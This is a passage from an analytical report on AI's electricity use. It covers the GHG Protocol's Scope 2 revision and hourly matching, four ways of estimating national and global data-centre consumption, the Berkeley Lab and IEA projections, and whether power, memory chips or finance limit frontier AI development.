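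Supporters of emissionality argue that it directs money to where it will cut emissions most. WattTime's *Experts warn GHG Protocol's Scope 2 accounting proposal focuses on accuracy* (2025) argues that the local hourly rules favour accuracy at the expense of impact. WattTime is a non-profit that supplies marginal emissions data, so it has an interest in the outcome. Its executive director, Gavin McCormick, told Trellis in *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* that a "third option" is cheaper than hourly matching and has more impact.

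However, emissionality depends on the counterfactual. The figure of 2,400 tonnes in the example is based on the assumptions that nobody else would have built the solar farm and that the farm replaces coal for its whole life. The buyer, the developer and the data supplier all benefit from a generous estimate. ACORE (2026), an American renewable energy trade group, wants a standard method for reporting such investments but opposes using it to replace market-based reports.

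### What power-system models find

The strongest evidence for hourly matching comes from the Princeton study, where it was the only strategy that consistently lowered emissions across the whole power system. In *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies*, EPRI, an American electricity research institute, used its own model of the US grid and found that hourly matching can reduce emissions, but that the effect depends on policy incentives, regional conditions and the available technology.

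The main argument against hourly matching is its cost. The GHG Protocol acknowledges research in which annual matching was effective, and cheaper than hourly matching, in some settings. Hourly matching gets expensive when a buyer has to cover the last few unmatched hours, such as those on windless nights. NYU Tandon's *New Study Highlights the Weather-Driven Costs of 24/7 Clean Power Matching* describes work with MIT that modelled several years of weather, because a portfolio that works in an average year may fall short in a bad one.

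The consultancy E3 (2024) raised a different problem with capacity-expansion models, which may miss how projects get funded. A model builds any plant that lowers total costs, but a real developer may be unable to borrow without a customer committed for many years. Long-term contracts can therefore bring about projects that a model would assume would be built anyway. E3 compared annual matching with two versions of hourly matching in a model of California, in work it says Meta sponsored. The financing argument doesn't depend on the sponsor. It is much stronger for a long contract with a new solar farm than for certificates bought each year from an old dam.

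Opponents also warn that strict rules would drive buyers away. Losing some buyers would do little harm if annual purchases barely reduce emissions, as in the Princeton model. But if projects get built because of those buyers' contracts, the loss could outweigh the gain from better-timed purchases by the companies that remain. On the available evidence, hourly matching is the better guide for a very large buyer such as an AI company, which can handle the extra work and buys enough to affect what gets built. The case for requiring it of small companies is much weaker.

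### The revision of the GHG Protocol

The GHG Protocol began revising its 2015 rules in 2022. A working group of about 45 experts drafted the changes, and GHG Protocol (2025) records that the organisation's standards board voted 10 to 1 that July to put them out for consultation. The proposal appeared on 20 October 2025. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) sets out its main points:

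- Large organisations would have to match certificates to their electricity use hour by hour.
- The clean power would have to come from a place that could plausibly deliver it to the user.
- Companies could claim only their proportional share of clean power that governments own or require utilities to supply.
- For electricity without certificates, companies would have to use a residual mix or, where none exists, a fossil-fuel factor. This would close the gap that made a fifth of the imaginary grid's emissions disappear.

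The proposal would exempt smaller organisations from hourly matching and protect some existing contracts. An early analysis suggested that most companies reporting to CDP, a large disclosure programme, would be exempt, but that the rules would still cover the vast majority of electricity use. Companies without hourly meters could estimate their use, if necessary by assuming it is the same every hour, which suits a data centre better than an office.

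GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) gives the ratings for mandatory hourly matching. The consultation had received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries when it closed on 31 January 2026. The table leaves out neutral answers and several groups, including consultants.

| Respondents | Number | Support | Low or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
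| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 62% |
| Non-profits | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Academics | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| Everyone who gave a rating | 909 | 22% | 70% |

The results partly reflect the respondents' interests, since companies would have to do the extra work and software providers could sell them the tools for it. Anyone could respond, and companies made up nearly half of those who rated the proposal, so the 70% indicates how much resistance the rule would face but not whether the rule is right.

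Among opponents of the hourly matching rule, 87% feared it would discourage companies from buying clean energy, and 86% objected to the administrative burden. Among supporters, 96% said hourly matching better reflects how grids work. *Coalition Aligns with Society Position on Scope 2 GHG Emissions Hourly Matching* (Morrison, 2026) reported in May that a coalition of 66 organisations had asked for hourly matching to be optional.

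When the standards board discussed the results on 14 July 2026, the staff described two theories of how purchases reduce emissions (minutes, GHG Protocol, *Independent Standard Board*, 2026). In one, strict rules on time, place and new construction make buyers pay for clean plants where and when the grid needs them. In the other, loose rules keep the market large and bring in more money. The staff suggested a separate measure for each theory, each supporting different claims.

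In an informal poll, well over half of the board supported developing two market-based measures, but the minutes record no formal decision. The feedback summary published two weeks later describes the outcome more firmly, as a direction the board had set. The board did not decide whether companies would have to report both measures, could choose between them, or would have to report only the stricter one.

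Reporting two measures would show readers what each kind of purchase achieves. For example, the operator of the solar-powered data centre above could report both 100% and 42%. But if both measures are optional, most companies will probably advertise the one that looks better. Requiring the stricter measure would prevent this, and it would cost large AI companies relatively little because their sites already have detailed meters.

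The timetable has also slipped. On 29 July, the GHG Protocol announced that it would merge its corporate rules with those of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Public consultation is now planned for the second quarter of 2027 and publication for the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). The combined standard should have separate statements for physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of a company's actions. Until it is published, the GHG Protocol advises companies that want to try this format not to subtract one kind of figure from another.

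Tim Mohin, the GHG Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis that the largest group of respondents wanted "a more rigorous standard" (*GHG Protocol adjusts standards update timelines*). The ratings for hourly matching don't show this, although the proposals on residual mixes and fossil-fuel factors received moderate support. The working group planned to meet in September to look for a compromise and to reconsider how companies might report avoided emissions. In October, Worland described the question of who is responsible for each tonne of emissions as still unsettled (*Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight You've Never Heard*, 2026).

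The delay also affects purchases. Trellis reports that fewer companies have signed long-term contracts for wind and solar power this year. John Powers, a former executive at Schneider Electric, blames uncertainty about the rules, as well as higher prices, which he attributes to demand from data centre companies.

Some organisations are acting before 2028. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which assesses companies' climate goals, has made hourly matching optional for now. But Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs* that its new rules will require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour. Google already tracks its clean energy hourly with time-stamped certificates, and Stauffer (2026) says in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* that the company is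 now using them more widely.

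## Adding up and forecasting national and global totals

No large AI company publishes both its number of requests and the average energy per request, so analysts estimate AI's total electricity use from servers sold, chips made, data centres built or electricity billed. Their totals can differ by a factor of two or more even without errors, because each measure covers a different part of the industry.

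### Four ways to count

Most official estimates start from equipment shipments. Researchers buy sales data from market-research firms, work out how many servers are still in use and multiply by the power each one probably draws. Berkeley Lab and the IEA both use this method. It covers server rooms that nobody can see from outside, but the sales data are also estimates. Smith and colleagues explain that analysts often forecast revenue and divide it by an assumed average price. Companies that design their own chips, such as Google, rarely disclose how many they install.

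Chip-supply estimates are based on how many AI chips manufacturers can produce. Alex de Vries-Gao, who made the 2023 estimate for ChatGPT as Alex de Vries, published one in the journal *Joule* in 2025. Most leading accelerators go through a packaging process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that joins the processor to its memory. De Vries-Gao estimated how many accelerators this process could turn out and multiplied that number by the power of the finished systems. Those made in 2023 and 2024 would draw 5.3 to 9.4 GW, or 46 to 82 TWh over a year, and he projected that the total could reach 23 GW by the end of 2025. Counting chips separates AI hardware well from other computing equipment, but you can't tell from the count which country the chips went to or whether they are in a warehouse waiting for a building with power. It also leaves out chips packaged elsewhere.

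Other researchers estimate total demand from an inventory of data centres. Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) describes a Harvard-led study, published in *Nature Sustainability* in November, of 403 "hyperscale" sites, the warehouse-sized data centres of the biggest operators. The researchers collected locations and building outlines, estimated each site's power capacity, and used it to estimate that the sites consume 82 TWh a year, about 2% of US electricity. That is an average of 23 MW per site. Unlike shipment data, an inventory shows where the demand is. For example, the sites in Oregon used the equivalent of 18.6% of the electricity sold in the state. But the inventory includes only sites that the researchers could find and verify, and they can't tell from a building's outline how many servers are running inside.

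Reports from companies and utilities come closest to meter readings. IEA (2026) puts the combined electricity use of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at 110 TWh in 2024, 20% more than in 2023. This total is partly an estimate, because the agency worked out Amazon's electricity use from its water use. Company totals also leave out operators that publish nothing, and when one company rents space in another's building, both may report the same electricity. Few utilities publish a separate figure for data centres, a gap that the EIA's proposed yearly survey would partly fill.

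### Why the totals differ

| Method | Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipments × modelled power | Smith and colleagues | 192 TWh in 2024 | All US data centres, without cryptocurrency mining |
| Chip supply | de Vries-Gao | 46 to 82 TWh a year | AI systems worldwide, from chips made in 2023 and 2024 |
| Facility inventory | Harvard-led study, in Fortune | 82 TWh a year | 403 hyperscale sites in the US |
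| Company reports | IEA | 110 TWh in 2024 | Four companies worldwide |

The Harvard-led study's total is only 43% of Berkeley Lab's, mainly because it leaves out smaller sites, company server rooms and any large site that the researchers could not verify. In Virginia, the study's 142 sites account for 15.5% of the state's electricity sales, but Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, estimates that data centres bought 28% of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. These percentages cover different years and different groups of customers, so they give only a rough idea of how much the study misses. The gap is smaller in Oregon, where the study's figure is 18.6% and a consultancy's estimate for 2025 is about 23%.

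The top of de Vries-Gao's range is also 82 TWh, but this is a coincidence. His figure covers AI hardware worldwide, while the Harvard-led figure covers everything the American sites do, including email and video streaming.

De Vries-Gao's 23 GW is also compatible with the IEA's figures, which imply that AI-focused data centres used roughly 150 TWh in 2025. The 23 GW is the projected power demand at the end of the year, after twelve months of installing new chips. If demand rose steadily from 9.4 GW in January to 23 GW in December, the year's total would be about 142 TWh, compared with about 200 TWh if demand were 23 GW all year.

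None of these methods cleanly separates AI from other computing. The IEA classifies whole data centres, so its AI-focused category includes some ordinary servers and omits the AI servers in older buildings. Berkeley Lab classifies servers, and counts some without accelerators as AI servers because they have extra memory and network equipment for AI work. Separating large language models from other AI is harder still. Most of the custom AI chips shipped in 2024 were Google's TPUs and Meta's own accelerators, in nearly equal numbers, and Meta designed its chips largely to rank posts and advertisements. A total for AI may therefore include a lot of electricity that large language models did not use.

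### Berkeley Lab's projection for the United States

Berkeley Lab's estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 is 4.7% of US electricity. In the main scenario of the June 2026 update, data centres use 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030, which would be 11.8%. Smith and colleagues calculate the electricity for servers in three steps:

- Servers in use = last year's servers + new shipments − retirements
- Average power = (utilisation × working power) + ((1 − utilisation) × idle power)
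- Yearly electricity = servers in use × average power × 8,760 hours × PUE

The forecast adds storage and network equipment in a similar way. Most of the growth comes from AI. Yearly shipments of accelerators rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030, when AI servers use 55% of data-centre electricity.

The update tests the main scenario by changing a few assumptions at a time.

| Change to the main scenario | US total in 2030 | Difference |
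|---|---|---|
| None | 649 TWh | |
| 15% fewer accelerators of all kinds | 578 TWh | −10.8% |
| 15% more custom chips, such as TPUs | 664 TWh | +2.4% |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9.1% |
| Inference servers: idle power and utilisation both 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh | +20.6% |
| All the low values together | 521 TWh | −19.6% |
| All the high values together | 843 TWh | +29.9% |

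The last two rows also include slightly wider ranges for server lifetime and for the utilisation of training servers.

Idle power and utilisation have the largest effect because inference servers spend so much of their time idle. A hypothetical AI server rated at 10 kilowatts draws 7.5 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. At 20% utilisation, it averages 3.1 kilowatts and uses just over half of its energy while idle. If it instead draws 3 kilowatts when idle and its utilisation is 30%, the average rises to 4.35 kilowatts, so the same number of servers would use 40% more energy.

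The evidence for both values is thin. Measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory support the 20% for idle power, and a hardware architect at a chip company agreed. But other industry experts suggested that idle power could reach 50% in commercial AI data centres, where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. At 50%, the imaginary server would average 5.5 kilowatts. Berkeley Lab assumes 30% even in its highest scenario. In the 2024 edition, the team assumed 40% utilisation for inference, then halved it after talking to industry experts. That change alone lowers the imaginary server's average power by about a quarter.

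Server lifetime affects the total less than might be expected. Cutting it from five years to four removes only the oldest servers, and a fast-growing market has relatively few of them.

The 133 TWh increase from higher inference energy is probably somewhat too large. Smith and colleagues kept the national average PUE at 1.36 in every scenario, but they estimate a PUE of 1.136 for sites with AI equipment. With the lower value, the increase would be about 111 TWh.

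All the scenarios use the same split between training and inference. Using data from the research firm Omdia, the team assumes that training took about 35% of AI servers' power in 2024 and will take 20% in 2030. The imaginary server would average 6.4 kilowatts at the 80% utilisation assumed for training, twice its average for inference. The projection will therefore be too low if developers keep more of their servers on training and experiments than Omdia expects.

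Smith and colleagues call the range from 521 to 843 TWh a stress test, because the assumptions are unlikely to all err in the same direction. The range is not a confidence interval, and it leaves out technical breakthroughs and shortages of grid power. The main scenario is best read as the electricity that the expected equipment would use if every server were in a building with enough power.

### The IEA's world total

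The IEA estimates that data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than in 2024, and projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of global electricity. It estimates that use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025 and projects that it will more than triple by 2030, to about 465 TWh. Use by conventional data centres is projected to grow by 40% over the same period, according to the slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), so a good part of the total increase would happen without the AI boom.

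Like Berkeley Lab, the agency starts mainly from server shipments, then adjusts for financing and for shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections. The 950 TWh figure is its Base Case, nearly unchanged from the 945 TWh it projected in April 2025. The 2025 edition also included a case with slower AI adoption and construction delays, which put the 2030 total at 670 TWh (Business Recorder). Its highest case, Lift-Off, put the total at roughly three times the 2024 level of 415 TWh. In the April 2026 update, the agency says the shortages have made such growth less likely before 2030, but it sees more room for surprises after that.

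The main scenarios in the IEA's annual *World Energy Outlook*, published in November, changed little from the year before, according to Carbon Brief's Evans (2026). But these scenarios cover all of the world's energy use, and data centres are such a small part of it that a large revision to their share would barely change the totals.

### Two projections that don't fit together

Berkeley Lab's projection of 649 TWh for the United States would be 68% of the IEA's 950 TWh for the world. The IEA projects only 425 TWh for the country in 2030, or 45% of the world total it projected in 2025. Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption* describes this as a rise of 130% from 2024, which implies about 185 TWh in that year. That is close to Berkeley Lab's 2024 figure of 192 TWh, so almost all of the gap comes from the forecasts. The IEA's figures imply growth of about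 15% a year, and Berkeley Lab's about 22%.

The 2030 totals of 950 TWh worldwide and 649 TWh for the United States can both be right only if data centres in the rest of the world use 301 TWh that year. They used about 230 TWh in 2024, so their use could grow by only about 71 TWh in six years. But the IEA expected the United States and China together to account for 80% of global growth, which works out at more than 180 TWh for China alone.

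The AI figures conflict in the same way. In Berkeley Lab's main scenario, AI servers in the United States use about 357 TWh, or 405 TWh including cooling and other overheads at a PUE of 1.136. The IEA puts AI-focused data centres worldwide at 465 TWh. The categories are not identical, but together these figures imply that the United States has nearly 90% of the world's AI computing, which few people in the industry would expect.

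Berkeley Lab may count some equipment that is abroad. Its data supplier has only a global figure for custom chips, so the team assigned all of them to the United States, though Google also runs TPUs in other countries, including the Netherlands and Taiwan. This can explain only a small part of the gap. Adding 15% more custom chips raised the total by 15 TWh, so all of them account for roughly 100 TWh. If a third of them were abroad, the total would fall from 649 TWh to about 616 TWh, still far above 425 TWh.

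The date of the data matters more. The IEA's US projection is from early 2025, while Berkeley Lab used shipment data up to November 2025. Smith and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to assumptions about future shipments. The IEA's allowance for shortages probably explains much of the rest, because Berkeley Lab does not limit growth to the power that grids can supply. EPRI's latest range for the United States in 2030, about 390 to 800 TWh, includes both projections.

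Combining Berkeley Lab's US figure with the IEA's projection for other countries gives about 1,170 TWh worldwide in 2030, close to the Lift-Off case. That is a reasonable upper figure if chip makers deliver the chips market researchers expect and operators find power for them. If grid connections delay construction, 950 TWh is more likely. The 649 and 950 TWh figures describe different futures, so presenting them as part of the same forecast would be a mistake.

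### Capacity, duplicate requests and old trends

Forecasts based on planned data centres tend to be too high because developers and utilities report power capacity, not expected energy use. Data centres use only around half of the grid capacity they request, by Berkeley Lab's estimate, because operators want spare capacity for maintenance and equipment failures. The 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW, but serving it would take about 148 GW of grid connections. Assuming that sites drew all 148 GW throughout the year would give nearly 1,300 TWh. Capacity also overstates energy use at sites with their own gas turbines, which the IEA calculates need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the demand they serve.

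Developers also apply for connections that they never use. Utilities have received requests for more power than their entire peak demand, which raised concerns that technology companies were approaching several utilities at once (Business Recorder). Suppose a developer planning one 1 GW data centre applies to three utilities to see which can connect it first. The applications add up to 3 GW, or 26 TWh a year at full power. If the developer then builds one site that draws half its capacity on average, the site uses 4.4 TWh a year, a sixth of that total.

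In Texas, requests from large electricity users to connect to the grid rose from about 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, according to the IEA. Data centres made up about three-quarters of the queue at the start of that period. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW. If all the projects in the queue were built and ran at full power, they would use about 2,000 TWh a year, twice the IEA's projection for all the world's data centres in 2030. Grid operators in several places now ask for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready, which should remove many speculative requests.

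Forecasts of computing's electricity use have long gone wrong by extending past growth. In the 1999 *Forbes* article *Dig More Coal—the PCs Are Coming*, Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote that the internet already used about 8% of US electricity. They predicted that the digital economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Part of their argument was that a typical PC and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts, several times what such machines drew in normal use. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Berkeley Lab checked the calculation and found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high.

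In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet and colleagues (2020) estimated that data centres worldwide used 194 TWh of electricity in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%, while the amount of computing they did rose 6.5-fold. Electricity use grew much more slowly than computing because energy per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year.

Much of that saving came from changes that operators can make only once. Companies moved work from half-empty server rooms to large cloud data centres, where one server could do the work of several and cooling took much less power. The largest operators have little left to gain from such changes, because at a PUE of 1.136, eliminating all cooling and power losses would save only 12%. Meanwhile, AI servers draw far more power than the conventional servers of the 2010s, and companies are installing them in large numbers.

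Extending the flat trend of the 2010s would also have produced a badly wrong forecast. US data centres used about 60 to 80 TWh around 2017, according to estimates that Smith and colleagues collected, and 192 TWh in 2024. Extending the present trend would be just as risky, because it would repeat the *Forbes* prediction with newer data. Berkeley Lab expects growth of 29% this year. At that rate, data centres would use almost 3,000 TWh in 2035, more than half of all the electricity the United States is expected to use in 2030.

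Shipment forecasts avoid some of these errors because they rely on orders and factory plans, but those cover only the next six months to two years. The supplier of Berkeley Lab's data cut its forecast of accelerator shipments in 2030 by as much as half between recent editions. Its revenue forecasts rose over part of that time because chip makers were moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. A researcher who updated the number of chips but not the electricity each one uses would have wrongly concluded that total electricity use would fall.

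### Whether efficiency lowers the total

According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If a tenfold drop applied to everything AI-focused data centres did, the 50% rise in their electricity use in 2025 would mean they did 15 times as much work. The agency reports that the number of active users tripled and revenue rose fivefold. Each user would then have had the models do about five times as much work, which is possible given the spread of reasoning models and agents.

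The tenfold figure is probably too high for the industry as a whole. The agency's April report gives two slower trends. Leading AI chips do 30% to 40% more computation per watt each year, and the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months. Together, these trends cut the energy needed for a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.8 a year. Better batching and other improvements in serving reduce it further, but not every operator makes them. With a factor of 3.8, AI-focused data centres would have done 5.7 times as much work in 2025.

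Growth in use has more than cancelled the savings from efficiency. When a developer makes a model twice as efficient, it usually soon uses the freed accelerators to serve more users, offer longer answers or train another model. As long as accelerators are scarce, total electricity use depends mainly on how many of them factories can make and data centres can power, and efficiency determines how much work they do.

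Short chatbot replies account for a small part of the total, so making them even more efficient would directly save very little electricity. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of all data-centre electricity. Adding 100 million agent tasks a day, at Bahi's 150 watt-hours each, would add another 5.5 TWh. Together these explain only a small share of the roughly 150 TWh used by AI-focused data centres. Training, experiments, video generation and recommendation systems must account for much of the rest, but the companies haven't published a breakdown.

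Some economists would say that greater efficiency raises total energy use, because cheaper computing makes new uses worthwhile. This is known as the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The IEA describes AI in these terms. The evidence is consistent with the idea but doesn't prove it, because models also became much more capable during the same years, and people might have used them more even if costs hadn't fallen.

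The IEA's High Efficiency Case assumes that people use AI as much as in the Base Case while models and equipment use less energy. Its total is therefore lower by design, so it doesn't settle the question either. For the total to be lower in practice, companies would have to respond to the savings by buying fewer chips, but so far they are buying more. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres, and the IEA expects that spending to rise by another 75% in 2026.

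## Judging whether power and water limit frontier development

Electricity or water limits the development of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, if a larger supply, at a price developers would pay, would give them more computing sooner. A long wait for either counts as a limit if the chips, money and buildings would be ready earlier, but a high price doesn't, because a developer can pay it and keep building. Forecasts of total demand can't show whether power is a limit, because they estimate how much power data centres will use, not how much more they would use if power were easier to get.

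### Electricity's share of the cost

A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. The IEA puts the price for large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana as low as $60 per megawatt-hour. At that price, the site's electricity would cost about $530 million a year.

The equipment costs far more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes two sets of loans for computing that Anthropic will use. Investors committed $34.5 billion for slightly more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems, and $15.2 billion, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt, for data centres that will hold 1.43 GW of equipment. Together, the systems and data centres cost about $45 billion per gigawatt, in the middle of the IEA's range of $40 billion to $50 billion.

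Anthropic is leasing the chips for five years, and the lease on one of the buildings can run for 20. The table spreads the costs over those periods. The higher electricity price is typical of a site that runs on its own gas turbines, which are fairly unreliable.

| Yearly cost of a 1 GW site | At $60 per MWh | At $200 per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $6.9 billion | $6.9 billion |
| Buildings | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
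| Electricity | $0.5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Total | $8.0 billion | $9.2 billion |
| Electricity's share | 7% | 19% |

These totals leave out staff, repairs and interest. At 5.75%, the rate on the largest part of the chip loan, interest on the chips alone would be about $2 billion in the first year, nearly four times the cheaper electricity bill.

More than tripling the electricity price raises the yearly cost by only 15%. Leaving the chips idle for a year wastes a fifth of their five-year life, or $6.9 billion, which is more than the $6.1 billion that the higher electricity price would add over all five years. A developer that already has chips should therefore pay almost any realistic price for power, so a shortage will mostly cause delays.

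### Why developers have to wait

A developer can build a data centre faster than it can get most of the electrical equipment, according to the IEA's figures.

| What the developer needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 1 to 2 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines | About 5 years |
| A grid connection | Up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains why connecting to the grid takes so long in the United States. Before connecting a new power plant or large customer, the grid operator simulates the network at peak demand to see which lines would overload. It usually handles requests in order of arrival and charges little for them, so developers file speculative ones. They have withdrawn 72% of requests made since 2000. When a project drops out, the operator may have to redo the studies for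 the projects behind it. The median wait for a new power plant rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. Data centres join a separate queue with similar problems.

The article argues that the country has enough electricity and lacks only connections. That is true for most of the year, but the article's own evidence shows that generation is also short at peak times. In 2025, PJM, the largest US grid operator, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand. The Texas operator, ERCOT, forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028.

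Company leaders say power is holding them back. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, which is almost exactly what the test is meant to establish. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects every future data centre to be "power-limited". These statements deserve some weight, but neither man said how much computing his industry was losing. Both also have something to gain from the claim, since Meta wants faster grid connections and Nvidia sells chips that do more work per watt.

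*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a March 2025 paper from the think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. However, the paper assumes this from the start and doesn't test whether shortages of chips or money are more limiting.

Companies' actions are better evidence of whether power limits development. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so it installed 422 MW of gas turbines on-site. A company would hardly take on that cost and trouble if it could get enough grid power in time.

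### On-site gas

The Memphis site also shows that a determined developer can get around the queue. Ostrovsky reports that xAI brought 140 MW of computing online in 122 days. The grid later supplied 150 MW, and the company removed some of the turbines.

Other developers will find this hard to repeat. The first stage was only about a seventh of a gigawatt, and turbines have become much harder to buy since then. The turbines also reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods.

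A site without a grid connection needs spare turbines, because each is available only 85% to 95% of the time. Ten 100 MW turbines could supply a 1 GW site, but if each is available 95% of the time and they fail independently, all ten would be working only 60% of the time. With 14 turbines, at least ten would be available for all but about four hours a year. That is 40% more capacity than the site uses, within the IEA's range of 30% to 70%. Even then, a fault in a shared gas pipeline could stop every turbine at once.

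Spare turbines make the electricity more expensive. With cheap American gas and turbines that are available 85% of the time, the IEA estimates a cost of $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour. More reliable turbines lower the cost, but it stays above $60. In Europe, where gas costs more, on-site power would cost $190 to $300, so nearly all these projects are in the United States.

Turbines also can't respond quickly enough to sudden changes in an AI data centre's demand. In one case the IEA describes, part of a training site went from 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, while a fast-starting turbine needs about five minutes to reach full output. Batteries can supply the difference. The agency expects data centres to have 20 to 25 GW of long-duration batteries in 2030, up from about 5 GW in 2025.

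Developers have announced or started over 100 GW of on-site gas plants, but the IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW to be running by 2030. Because some of the turbines would be spares, these plants could supply 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand. Satellite images support this cautious forecast, showing that developers had not begun site preparation in February 2026 for three-quarters of the 50 GW of projects the agency could track.

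In the United States, on-site power plants would cover 6% to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity to 2030. The industry as a whole would still need the grid, but on-site power could make a large difference to a few frontier developers, which need only a few gigawatts each for their biggest training sites.

### Flexible demand and sites abroad

Power companies build their grids for a few hours of peak demand a year, so much of their capacity is idle the rest of the time. In a 2025 Duke University study, Norris and colleagues calculated that existing US grids could serve another 76 GW of demand if the new customers cut their yearly electricity use by 0.25% at peak times. That equals 22 hours a year of complete shutdown, or 88 hours at three-quarters of full power.

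For the 1 GW site above, this would cost about $20 million, or 0.25% of the yearly cost, while waiting a year with chips already bought would waste billions. The 76 GW is slightly more than the average demand that Berkeley Lab projects for all US data centres in 2030, and the grid was already serving about 30% of that projected demand in 2024.

The 76 GW is a national total, though, so the lines to a particular site may not be able to carry another gigawatt. Grid operators would also have to trust data centres to cut their demand when asked. As Ostrovsky points out, data centres would already be doing this if it were easy. Training is probably the best work to pause, because a developer can save a run's progress and resume it later, whereas customers notice when a chatbot stops answering. On-site batteries or generators could also replace the grid power, so that no work has to stop.

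Developers can also build in other countries. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Gulf states offering energy and capital to attract them. In June, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates to have the computing power of 250,000 H100s this month and 2 million by January 2028, which would put it among the largest in the world.

Building abroad swaps the risk of a slow grid connection for political and military risks. The IEA notes that data centres have been targets in conflict zones. An April analysis of the war in Iran, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, concluded that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction but probably wouldn't derail it.

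### Memory, chips and money

More power would not produce more computing unless developers had chips to run on it. The tightest part of the chip supply this year has been high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an accelerator's processor and feed it data. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that current production can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. Memory prices rose roughly tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and inventories fell from nearly four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes about two years to start operating.

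The war has also threatened chip production. Factories use helium to cool equipment and keep it clean, and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the fighting damaged its plants. Chip makers have so far relied on stocks and other suppliers.

Epoch AI estimates that all the world's AI data centres had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. Adding 25 GW in a year is therefore very fast growth, but 25 GW is still an upper limit. In the IEA's main projection, capacity grows at about that rate.

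Power is therefore a weaker limit than one would expect from the connection queues. Even if every data centre could connect to the grid tomorrow, the supply of memory chips would still limit new servers to about 25 GW a year. Faster connections would let some sites open sooner, especially in the United States, and save developers the cost of on-site turbines. But once the industry was using all the available memory, more connections would not allow more servers until new memory factories opened.

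Chip sales also suggest that buyers expect to find power. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs, measured by total computing power, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Companies would probably not buy so many chips if they expected most of them to sit in storage. But shipments can't rule out months of delay, because a chip counts as sold before it is installed.

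Money could become the limit instead. The IEA estimates that data centres will need $3.9 trillion of investment from 2026 to 2030. The largest cloud companies and their newer rivals have announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, which would absorb almost all the cash their businesses generate. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that five of the largest companies were on course for their capital spending to exceed the cash their businesses generate in the third quarter, so they would have to borrow or use savings to cover the difference.

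Anthropic's loans suggest that lenders are willing to finance frontier development. The company had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced its plans, yet investors have since put up nearly $50 billion. Much of that relied on larger companies' promises to cover losses. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the chip loan, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without its support pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

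In its introduction to a discussion with executives from three smaller cloud companies, The Information instead calls capital the main bottleneck. Both views can be right, because a small company without a backer like Broadcom or Google faces much harder financing terms. Finance could also tighten faster than the other limits, because investors can change their minds in weeks, while a shortage of turbines or memory takes years to develop or clear.

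Frontier developers are better placed than the rest of the industry in all these shortages. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a leading developer could outbid other users for chips in buildings that already have power. Frontier developers also rent computing capacity from each other. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in and around Memphis.

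The evidence so far suggests that power limits many individual sites in the United States but probably not frontier development as a whole. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, throughout the period of these complaints. More power might have made it double faster, but memory would have limited the gain.

### The United States and China

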